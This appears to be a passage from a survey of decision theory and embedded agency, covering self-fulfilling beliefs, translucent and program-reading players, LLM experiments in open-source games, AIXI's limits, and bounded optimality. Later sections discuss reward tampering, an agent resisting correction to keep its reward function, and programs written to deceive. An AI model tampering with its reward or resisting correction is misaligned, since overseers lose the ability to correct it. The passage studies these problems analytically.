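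The engineer could make the motor easier to learn by biasing it towards whatever is useful, but the stronger the bias, the more the wiring determines the outcome instead of the robot. Demski presented these difficulties as reasons for pessimism, not as proof that a FixDT agent can't learn. Choosing only among attracting fixed points may be enough, as long as the valuable ones are attracting and the agent doesn't start with too much weight on the wrong hypothesis.

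### The mountaineer's leap

William James defended choosing a self-fulfilling belief long before anyone had a formal theory of it. In *Is Life Worth Living?* (1895), he imagined a climber who can escape from a dangerous spot only by a terrible leap, and who will tremble and fall if he doubts he can make it. James concluded that it is wise in such a case to believe what one needs to be true, because believing it helps make it true. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), he applied the idea to friendship, since people who wait for proof that others like them may never be liked. He limited this permission to pressing, important choices that the evidence can't settle.

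James's climber needs only a belief that helps, but FixDT allows only beliefs that turn out to be correct. Suppose the climber's chance of success is $0.2+0.5x$, where $x$ is the climber's credence in success. The only fixed point is 0.4. Certainty would raise the chance of success to 70%, but FixDT rules it out because the climber would still be overconfident. Under FixDT, the climber therefore has only a 40% chance of success.

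This is a lot to give up for accuracy, and it is hard to blame a climber who refuses. A defender of FixDT can reply that a climber who understood the situation couldn't keep the belief anyway. Someone who is certain of success, and knows the formula, can work out that the chance is only 70%. Adopting that credence lowers the chance to 55%, and each further adjustment lowers it again, to 47.5% and eventually toward 40%. James's advice therefore works best for people who don't examine their own confidence too closely. Bob doesn't have this problem, because the more confident he is, the more confidence is justified.

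### Predicting and deciding

FixDT treats a decision as a prediction that makes itself true. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short forum post, takes a similar view and concludes that weakness of will shouldn't exist in anyone who can predict themselves well enough. A reader objected that a person can know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else.

In *Prediction and Decision*, a paper for the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi (2026) explains why the objection is a good one. You can come to expect that you'll lose a match either by predicting it or by deciding to lose. When you predict it, you consider whether you will lose and rely on evidence that your opponent is better, whereas when you decide, you consider whether to lose and rely on reasons in favour of losing.

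In one of Hieronymi's examples, you let neuroscientists put a chip in your brain, and they tell you that they'll make you decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk, but the prediction doesn't make you walk. To walk intentionally, you still have to decide to, and you will do that by thinking about the walk, not the chip. The robot with the self-fulfilling motor needs no separate decision, because its credence moves the motor directly. People may work somewhat like this robot in cases such as Bob's, where confidence itself improves the jump, but not in most of what they do.

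Hieronymi argues that a person who is certain of what they'll do can still decide whether to do it, which some philosophers have denied. Your best friend may be sure that you will adopt a child, and you may trust your friend's judgment enough to become sure too, before you have made up your mind. As you come to see the reasons for adopting, the prediction looks better and better, and you don't have to forget it to decide. Whether you adopt still depends on your decision, and you can be certain that you will because you are certain how you will decide.

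A problem arises when an agent's prediction conflicts with his reasons. Professor Procrastinate, for example, has good reason to write a review but predicts that he won't. Hieronymi recommends that he either change the prediction, perhaps by betting that he'll finish, or decline the invitation. FixDT leads to much the same recommendation if "I will write it" is not a fixed point for him. But if believing that he'll write the review would make him write it, then under FixDT he should believe it.

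Hieronymi borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen White, in which a man called Pierre uses a prediction as an excuse. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he reveals it now, while it will impress people. White objects that Pierre is treating his own weakness as an opportunity. Hieronymi objects that Pierre acts on the same poor reasons he would reject if he could count on himself. Pierre's prediction may be correct, but if he would keep the secret once he believed he would, that belief is also a fixed point, and FixDT requires him to compare the two before he says anything.

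## What do agents gain and lose when others can read their minds?

Pierre's friend would probably have kept quiet if Pierre's weakness had shown on his face. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose, ordinarily treats players as *opaque*, meaning that a change in one player's plan doesn't affect the others' plans. In a *Nash equilibrium*, its central concept, no player could do better by changing only their own plan.

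In the prisoner's dilemma, this assumption leads to mutual defection. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In the only equilibrium, each player gets 1, though both would get 3 if they cooperated.

### A ride out of the desert

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man whose car breaks down in the desert. A stranger offers to drive him home for a reward, which the man can pay only once they arrive. The man always does what is best for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly. He knows he will have no reason to pay once he is home, so the stranger doesn't believe his promise and drives off without him. Philosophers call this case *Parfit's hitchhiker*.

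Suppose the ride is worth $1 million to the man and the reward is $100. If the stranger always takes people who would pay, the man does better on average by being one of them, as long as the stranger recognizes more than one in 10,000 non-payers. But once home, a causal decision theorist will keep the $100, just as he would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if both were transparent. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), argued instead that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, so the man should pay.

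Gauthier's *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever gives it the best outcome given the others' choices. Gauthier assumed that people's dispositions are translucent, meaning that others can judge them better than by guessing but not with certainty.

Let a fraction $r$ of the population be constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability $p$, and otherwise both defect. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, it wrongly trusts the other with probability $q$. With our payoffs, the averages are

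$$\text{constrained: }1+2rp-(1-r)q,\qquad \text{straightforward: }1+4rq.$$

Constrained maximisers do better if $p/q$ is greater than $(1+3r)/2r$, which is about 2 if nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, 2.5 if half the population is, and 6.5 if only a tenth is. Strangers fall well short of this threshold. In the pooled experiments on guessing other people's choices, a guesser who trusts 80% of cooperators has a ratio of only about 1.2. Gauthier's argument is therefore more convincing for people who know each other well, and least convincing where constrained maximisers are rare.

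### If a change of plan might show

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) extends game theory to players who think that others may notice a change of plan. In its opening example, two large firms are deciding whether to sue each other, and each firm's plan may leak from its boardroom. Suppose that suing brings in $1 million, being sued costs $50 million, and each firm believes the other will sue only if it hears of a planned lawsuit. A 3% chance of a leak is then enough to deter both firms, because the expected loss of $1.5 million from being sued back exceeds the $1 million gain.

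In our prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players intend to cooperate. If one switches to defection, the other notices with probability $t$ and defects too. Switching is then worth

$$5(1-t)+1\cdot t=5-4t,$$

compared with 3 for cooperating, so cooperation pays once $t$ reaches 1/2. Unlike in the twin prisoner's dilemma, a causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning, because switching would *cause* the other player to defect.

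In the general theory, each player has ordinary beliefs about what the others will do if she keeps to her plan, and *counterfactual beliefs* about what they would do if she switched. Her plan is rational if she expects to do at least as well by keeping it as by switching to any other.

Since counterfactual beliefs can be almost anything, this rules out very little. A strategy is certain to be irrational only if it is *minimax dominated*, meaning its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other strategy. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games* (Fourny, 2017) gives an example in which both players have the same three options. The table shows one player's payoffs.

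| Your choice | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

C gives you at most 3 and A gives you at least 5, so A is always better than C. The same is true for the other player. Once both of you rule out C, B gives at most 7 and A gives at least 8, so only A is left.

To justify the second step, you must expect the other player to avoid C even if you change your own choice. Halpern and Pass call the full assumption *common counterfactual belief of rationality*. Under this assumption, everyone is rational, each player believes that the others would still be rational if she switched, each believes that the others would still believe this, and so on. They prove that players who meet this condition can play exactly the strategies that survive repeated deletion of minimax-dominated ones. If the players also believe that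 switching would leave everyone else's plans and beliefs unchanged, the ordinary theory applies.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the theory deletes neither strategy, because cooperating can bring 3 and defecting may bring only 1. It therefore permits cooperation without recommending it. It even permits one player to cooperate while the other defects, if the cooperator has guessed wrong. Halpern and Pass's version of equilibrium rules this out by also requiring that each player get at least the 1 she could guarantee herself. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria under this definition.

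Stronger assumptions about prediction can narrow the choice to one outcome. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) considers players who would correctly predict each other whatever they did. In this example, one player picks a row and the other a column, and the row player's payoff is listed first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
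| F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The Nash equilibrium is F and C, which gives the row player 5 and the column player 6. The row player can guarantee 5 by choosing F, and the column player can guarantee 3 by choosing C. Only three outcomes give each player at least that much: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). If these are the only possibilities, the row player can guarantee 6 by choosing D and the column player can guarantee 8 by choosing A. That leaves only (6, 8), which is better for both players than the Nash equilibrium. This procedure sometimes eliminates every outcome, but if one survives, no other outcome is better for both players.

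### Do people act as if others could read them?

Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, use these ideas to explain why people cooperate in experiments. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the other player $b$. A player who intends to cooperate expects the other to cooperate with probability $\beta$, and thinks that the other would notice a switch with probability $\alpha$ and then defect. Cooperating is worth $\beta b-c$ and defecting is worth $(1-\alpha)\beta b$, so cooperation is rational when

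$$\alpha\beta b\ge c.$$

We would therefore expect people to cooperate more as the benefit rises or the cost falls, and they do. In one experiment, close to 80% cooperated when the benefit was ten times the cost.

The model also explains why group size has opposite effects in different games. In a *public goods game*, each of $N$ players has a dollar, and every dollar contributed to a common pool pays each player $\rho$ dollars. Contributing is rational if $\alpha\beta\rho(N-1)\ge1-\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.5, $\alpha\beta$ must be at least 1/3 in a group of four but only 1/9 in a group of ten, because a larger group contains more people who might notice and respond. Larger groups do contribute more in experiments. But in price competition, the cheapest firm makes all the sales, so a high price is profitable only if every rival also charges one. The model therefore predicts less cooperation with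 more firms, and experimenters found this too.

Capraro and Halpern can also explain an odd result from the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% did when they didn't. Once the other player has made and revealed a choice, it can't change in response to yours, so being readable no longer gives you a reason to cooperate.

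The model fits well, but that is weak evidence that people think this way. It predicts the direction of each effect but not its size, and experimenters already knew about these effects. Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that another model, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, explains the same patterns in these games. They had no measurement of $\alpha$.

The participants also played anonymously through computers, so nobody could see their faces. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory. Those beliefs would have to be exaggerated even for everyday life, because many people cooperate when the benefit is less than five times the cost, which is too little to justify cooperating with strangers. People do seem to exaggerate in this way. In 1998 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria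 Medvec found that people overestimate how well others can detect their lies and feelings, a bias the psychologists called the *illusion of transparency*.

### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can be completely transparent to each other. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and returns a move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

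The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. A player who submits any other program against it gets at most 1. But CliqueBot also defects against a program that differs from it by one blank line. A more tolerant program could run the other program and copy its move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

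*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes the *ε-grounded Fair Bot*, a program that avoids the endless loop. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies the result. When two Fair Bots meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, until one of them cooperates without running another simulation. Every program in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate and get 3. If ε is 5%, this takes 20 runs on average.

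A player who submits a program that always defects gets 5 in the 5% of cases where Fair Bot cooperates without looking, and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.2. More generally, if the other program cooperates with probability $x$, Fair Bot cooperates with probability $y=0.05+0.95x$. The other player's average is then

$$1-x+4y-xy,$$

which rises with $x$ and reaches its maximum of 3 when the program always cooperates. Fair Bot itself risks little, since it averages 0.95 against a constant defector instead of the 1 it would get by defecting.

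This method can fail when there are three players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that each program would then have to simulate two others. Each simulation would start $2-2\varepsilon$ new ones on average, so the number of simulations could grow without end.

Other programs cooperate only if they can prove that cooperating is safe. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analyse one called DupocBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Since the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit DupocBot.

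Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if their search limit is high enough, though this is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The explanation uses *Löb's theorem*, which says that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be the statement that both DupocBots cooperate. If S had a short enough proof, both would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then shows that S has a proof short enough for both to find. Oesterheld shows that Fair Bot and proof-based programs can also cooperate with each other.

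Duclaux and colleagues then studied programs that get only partial information about each other. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program that this information removes. In one series of simulations, the programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that their partner was suitable. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency, but at 48% a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

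The kind of information players have about each other's programs also matters. Suppose each player can always replace a program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes a different move. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the equilibrium outcomes are then the same as in the ordinary game, provided players don't randomise over programs. A program that behaves well in every test and defects only in the real game therefore gets no benefit from passing the tests.

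### Language models as players

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play games of this kind. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every other name in the code was scrambled too.

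They then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with our payoffs. Each player could see the other's last program before writing a new one. They told some players only to maximise their score, others also to avoid deception, and a third group to deceive when it helped. The deceivers exploited the honest players only moderately. The programs examined each other's code most in the first contest and less later, as the players settled on simple rules that repay cooperation with cooperation. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate evolution, populations of honest players and populations of deceivers were both stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, neither survived, and the players with no instructions about deception took over.

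Language models may also respond to much vaguer information. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma. With no information about the other player, eight of them almost always defected. The models were then told how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100%. As the stated similarity rose, six models switched from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and never at 100%.

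This could be sensible evidential reasoning, since a similar player will probably make a similar choice. But many of the models didn't check whether the score was meaningful. When Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, only two recognised it as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. The models also tended to overestimate their similarity to another player after reading its answers and explanations. On very difficult exam questions, they judged each other highly similar even though their answers often differed. A false similarity score could therefore persuade many of these models to cooperate with a player that intends to defect.

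### When being readable costs you

Being readable helps in the prisoner's dilemma, where the other player rewards your intention to cooperate, but in a game of chicken the other player can exploit your intention to swerve. Two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Suppose both intend to swerve, but with probability $t$ the other driver notices your intention and goes straight. Your expected payoff is $2-t$, which falls as you become easier to read. In poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, an opponent who can read you has no reason to use the information in your favour.

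Someone who can tell that you would give in to a threat has a reason to threaten you. Parfit discusses a case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a robber says he will kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational for a while. The robber can see that threats no longer affect the man, so carrying them out would be pointless. The drug protects the man's family only because the robber can see its effects.

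Players can also use programs to make threats. Suppose your opponent submits a program that defects half the time if yours always cooperates with it, and always defects otherwise. You get 1.5 on average by cooperating and at most 1 by doing anything else, so you accept, and your opponent gets 4. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the general result, a *folk theorem* under which program equilibria can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone. These outcomes include both the equal split of 3 each and the deal in which you get 1.5. Transparency makes both agreements possible, and who gets the better deal may depend on who commits first.

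Even a small difference in what an agent does without proof can leave it worse off. CupodBot is DupocBot's opposite, because it cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. To find out what happens when they meet, Duclaux and colleagues swap the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs. This turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. CupodBot can't prove that DupocBot will defect, so it cooperates and gets nothing.

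An agent may even be worse off for *knowing* more. Suppose you and I each have to name the colour of a hidden card, which is equally likely to be red or black. You go first, and I hear your answer. We get $2 each if we name the same colour. Otherwise, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. If neither of us has seen the card, I name the opposite colour from you, and we each expect $3. If I know you have looked, I copy your answer and we get $2 each, so looking has cost you a dollar on average. But if you look without my knowing, I still name the opposite colour, and you get $6.

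The game theorist Abraham Neyman showed in 1991 that extra information can harm a player only if others know she has it. If they don't know, they will act as they would have anyway, and she can ignore what she has learned. A readable agent can't rely on this protection, because others may see what it knows. It may therefore have good reason to refuse free information, even if it follows causal decision theory.

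### Which preferences survive when others can see them

If others respond to what you want, you can end up materially better off by wanting something other than your own material gain. Economists have studied this since the early 1990s, when Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed the *indirect evolutionary approach*. In this approach, preferences determine how people act, but material payoffs determine how common each preference becomes in the next generation.

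Suppose some people in our prisoner's dilemma prefer to cooperate with anyone who shares this preference, and everyone else cares only about their own payoff. If preferences are visible, the cooperative people get 3 from each other and 1 from everyone else, while selfish people always get 1, so the cooperative preference spreads no matter how rare it is at first. If preferences are hidden, selfish people get more than cooperators from every kind of partner, so selfishness takes over.

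Visible preferences can also evolve towards aggression. In chicken, suppose some drivers enjoy danger so much that they never swerve. If ordinary drivers can recognise these daredevils, they get out of the way. When two ordinary drivers meet, each swerves half the time, which is the equilibrium for two drivers who can't tell what the other will do, and they average 1.5. If a fraction $s$ of drivers are daredevils, the average payoffs are

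$$\text{daredevil: }3(1-s),\qquad \text{ordinary: }s+1.5(1-s).$$

These are equal when 60% of drivers are daredevils. Everyone then averages 1.2, less than if all drivers were ordinary. If nobody can recognise a daredevil, the advantage disappears, because ordinary drivers respond only to how often people go straight overall.

The result depends on which preferences can arise. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya allowed every possible preference. They found that when preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient. The daredevils' population would not last, because a new type that recognised its own kind, and did better when meeting them, could invade it. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Even a slight chance of seeing another person's preferences can make some inefficient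 equilibria unstable, including mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. These models assume that nobody can fake a preference, a strong assumption about people, since defectors can work to look trustworthy.

### When beliefs are part of the payoff

So far, other people's beliefs have mattered only because of how those people act. In *psychological game theory*, which John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced in 1989, payoffs can depend directly on beliefs. Suppose a diner who will never return is deciding whether to leave a $10 tip. Leaving nothing saves $10, but the diner feels guilty about disappointing the waiter, and this guilt is as bad as losing $15 multiplied by the waiter's credence that a tip is coming. The diner therefore tips if he thinks this credence is above two thirds. Waiters get tips if they expect them and not otherwise, so expecting a tip and expecting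 none are both fixed points. The standard model fails here because the diner cares about the waiter's belief itself, even if nobody can read minds and the belief doesn't affect anything the waiter does.

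## What changes when the mind is a physical part of the world?

The waiter's hopes affect what the diner wants to do, but they don't change how he thinks. A bottle of wine would change how he weighs $10 against his guilt, whatever he sees or hears, so it breaks the inward condition, as the secretly infused painkiller does.

Yudkowsky gives more extreme examples, a psychedelic mushroom that changes how an agent thinks and an anvil that destroys the agent. People can plan for both. Someone about to eat the mushroom can hand her car keys to a friend, because she expects to have poor judgment for a few hours. To plan this way, she has to think of her mind as an object that other objects can affect.

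### Why AIXI can't plan for the mushroom

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and return percepts, so they can predict only what AIXI will perceive if it takes certain actions. When AIXI plans, it assumes that at every later step it will take the best action, given what it has seen by then. No hypothesis can contradict this assumption, because the hypotheses don't predict AIXI's actions.

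Suppose eating the mushroom gives a reward of 1 and makes AIXI's next ten actions random. On each of those steps, the best action earns 2 and a random action earns 1 on average. Eating the mushroom is then worth 11, and leaving it alone is worth 20. But AIXI values eating it at 21, because it expects to choose the best action all ten times, so it eats the mushroom.

Experience doesn't help. After its first mushroom, AIXI has a record of ten erratic actions, but it judges its hypotheses only by how well they predicted the percepts that followed. It may learn from the record exactly which action gives a reward of 2 and which give less, and it will then be even more confident of getting 21 next time.

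The anvil case is less clear-cut. AIXI can't represent a world that goes on without it, but it can represent an end to its percepts. A program may stop producing output, and the probabilities of the possible next percepts then add up to less than 1. Meulemans and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the history ends. AIXI therefore has a reason to avoid actions that it thinks would end the history if it otherwise expects positive rewards, and to seek them out if it expects negative ones. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, grants that such hypotheses exist, but describes them as predictions that everything will end, including AIXI.

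AIXI also can't represent an inspection of its code. Suppose a buyer examines the computer AIXI runs on and pays only if the program there never breaks a promise. AIXI can learn that the buyer doesn't pay, but not that the buyer would have paid a different program, because its hypotheses relate only actions and percepts, and its program is neither. AIXI may also discover keystrokes after which the buyer does pay. If those keystrokes work by replacing AIXI with another program, that program will make the later choices, but AIXI plans as if it will still make them.

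### Could AIXI learn to avoid the anvil?

*Anvil Problem*, a page on the Alignment Forum, quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". The argument doesn't quite support this, because some of AIXI's hypotheses predict that the anvil would end the history, and whether AIXI acts on them depends on its prior and its experience. The difficulty is that an agent that drops the anvil can't learn from the result.

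Hutter suggested that a person could watch AIXI and press a reward or punishment button, and so punish it as soon as it began to lift the anvil. Bensinger objects in *The Problem with AIXI* that such training leaves the underlying mistake in place. AIXI could even learn to predict the readings of a sensor aimed at its own memory chips and still be confident that damage to its body would never corrupt its memories. It would learn to avoid the dangers its trainers had thought of, but it would have no general reason to avoid others.

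Some of Bensinger's readers proposed better lessons. One imagined several AIXI-like machines that could read each other's inputs. If an anvil hit one, the others would receive garbage from it and might infer that an anvil would do the same to them. Another replied that the loss of a twin is only one more percept, since the survivor's own input continues as before. A third suggested running one agent on many machines in different places. The agent would lose some sensors and actuators with each machine it lost, so it could learn to protect the rest. This seems a plausible way to learn caution, although the agent would be generalising from losing some channels to losing all of them, which it could never observe.

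One reader, a parent, pointed out that small children would also maim or kill themselves without supervision. Bensinger agreed that a better design might not be enough, and said the key question was whether AIXI ever grows up. It might in the case of anvils, but it doesn't in the mushroom example, because no amount of data about percepts bears on the assumption that misleads it.

### Tampering with one's own reward

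An agent may also alter its own mind on purpose. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau) considers AIXI-like agents whose code the environment can read and overwrite, and gives them a "delusion box" for changing their own inputs. An agent that seeks a high reward reading may find it easier to change the reading than to do its task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this *reward tampering*. The agent may tamper with the function that computes its reward or with the information that function receives. In a similar case in the 1950s, experimenters let rats stimulate their own brains' pleasure centres by pressing a button, and the rats pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep.

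Everitt and colleagues analyse the problem with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows from cause to effect connect an agent's decisions to its rewards. In their diagram of tampering with the reward function, the route the designers intend runs from the agent's action to the next state of the world, and from that state to the reward. A second route runs from the action to the agent's reward function at the next step, and from that function to the reward. Tampering could therefore increase the agent's reward, although the diagram doesn't show that it will. An agent that simply maximises the reward it receives has no reason to prefer the intended route.

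The example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended reward is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks. By mistake, the agent's reward function starts out reversed. Passing the square where the user stands corrects it, and the agent can also step on two squares that reverse the reward for rocks or for diamonds. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and all three fit in the goal area. The table shows the reward per step for three possible agents once they have finished moving things.

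| How the agent plans | What it does | Reward received | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its present reward function, but foresees that the function may change | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses its present reward function, and plans as if its later choices would follow it too | Passes the user, gets the correction and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

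The second and third agents use a remedy that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$, and $\Theta_t$ the reward function the agent has then. At step $k$, an ordinary agent maximises the first of these sums, and an agent with Schmidhuber's remedy maximises the second:

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

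Under the second sum, the agent can no longer raise its score by installing a more generous function later. The second agent still has a reason to protect its present function, because a corrected version of itself would remove the rocks. The third agent ignores the possibility of being corrected, so it neither resists correction nor seeks it. It gets corrected because the user is standing on its path to the goal.

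This safety result holds only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent may want to change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The same incentive favours visible cooperative preferences in the prisoner's dilemma, so an agent whose goals others can read may have a reason to tamper with its reward function even if it uses Schmidhuber's remedy.

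Another solution is for the agent to treat the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed reward function that it never observes. The agent then gains nothing by changing the evidence unless the change makes it more informative. But the agent might still forcibly interrogate the user to find out more. The designers also have to tell the agent how the user's corrections relate to what the user wants, and if they get this wrong, the agent may ignore a good correction.

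Whether tampering breaks the inward condition depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. Sutton and Barto put the reward function outside it, so in their model tampering is an ordinary action that earns high reward. If the reward function is part of the mind, tampering breaks the condition, because the agent uses its actuators to change its own mind by a route other than its percepts. The agent has the same incentive to tamper in both cases.

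### When to stop thinking

A physical mind needs time and energy to think, and the world doesn't wait for it. Suppose a delivery robot could save up to 60 seconds by planning its route, and every ten seconds of planning halves the saving it has yet to find. After planning for $t$ seconds, its net gain in seconds is

$$60\left(1-2^{-t/10}\right)-t.$$

The robot arrives earliest if it plans for about 21 seconds, which saves about 25 seconds overall compared with not planning. If it plans for a minute, it finds very nearly the best route but arrives about a second later than if it hadn't planned. The robot therefore has to choose how long to plan as well as which route to take.

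Working out when to stop also takes time, and so does deciding whether to work it out. *Bounded optimality*, a standard that Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed in the 1990s, avoids this regress by comparing complete programs. If $L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V(l,M,E)$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on it in environment $E$, the best program is

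$$\arg\max_{l\in L_M}V(l,M,E).$$

The comparison penalizes each program for every second it uses, including those it spends deciding how long to think. A simple rule like "plan for 21 seconds, then go" might perform best, even though it will sometimes stop planning just before it would have found a better route. On a machine twice as fast, the best rule would be to plan for about 15 seconds.

Bounded optimality thus evaluates a policy together with the thinking that produces it, much as finding the best answer in a policy-dependent environment requires comparing whole policies. It defines the best program but doesn't provide a way to find it. If the robot compared programs itself, the comparison would also use its resources, so a designer or a long process of trial and error has to find the best program, or at least a good one.

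### A model that has to contain its modeller

An embedded agent's model of the world should include the agent itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than its world can't store even one fully accurate hypothesis of that world. Bayesian learning normally starts from a list of hypotheses and rules out the wrong ones, so it is unclear what the agent should do if all of them are wrong.

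AIXI has a related problem, although its memory is unlimited. It needs more computing power than any of the programs it considers, so its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI. The grain-of-truth condition therefore fails, and AIXI's predictions are no longer guaranteed to become accurate.

The obvious remedy is to have the agent predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call such an agent *joint AIXI*, and note that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail. They consider a world that repeats each of the agent's actions back to it as a percept. Ordinary AIXI soon learns this, but joint AIXI may never become reliably confident of it if the actions follow a certain uncomputable pattern. Joint AIXI weights hypotheses by how well they predicted the actions as well as the percepts, so a hypothesis that is right about the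 percepts can be outweighed because it predicted the actions badly.

This is a worst case, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a pattern of actions. Wyeth and Hutter also show that rescaling its predicted probabilities so that they always add up to 1 removes the fault in worlds without chance events. It is still unknown whether this also works in worlds with chance events.

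*Reflective oracles* offer a more complete solution. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions which may be beyond any program. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than $q$?", even if the program itself consults the oracle. This seems impossible, because a program could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half and then do the opposite of what the answer suggests. If the oracle answers yes, the probability is 0, and if it answers no, the probability is 1, so either answer is wrong.

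The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering yes or no at random, with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time. The rules allow either answer when the probability is exactly $q$, so answering at random doesn't break them. The same mathematical step filled the gap in the graph of credences, and here the oracle's freedom to randomise justifies it.

If AIXI's hypotheses are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, AIXI itself can be a program of the same kind. Each of these *reflective AIXIs* can then include worlds containing several of them among its hypotheses, so the list of hypotheses no longer has to keep growing to cover the agents that use it. Wyeth and Hutter add that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so an ordinary program could approach reflective AIXI's choices. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited time to think, and the oracle does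 not explain how a small agent could model a large world. It is also unclear how reflective AIXI would treat a chance to improve itself.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI considers worlds that contain agents like itself, but it treats its own actions as coming from outside. In Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, each hypothesis is a *universe* $\lambda$ that predicts the agent's actions along with its percepts. The agent therefore revises the weight $w$ of each universe twice per step, once after acting and once after receiving the percept:

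$$w(\lambda\mid h_t,a_t)\propto w(\lambda\mid h_t)\,\lambda(a_t\mid h_t),\qquad w(\lambda\mid h_t,a_t,e_t)\propto w(\lambda\mid h_t,a_t)\,\lambda(e_t\mid h_t,a_t).$$

An ordinary Bayesian agent updates its beliefs only on what it observes. An agent that also updates on its own actions will, when it finds itself cooperating, give more weight to universes where agents like it cooperate.

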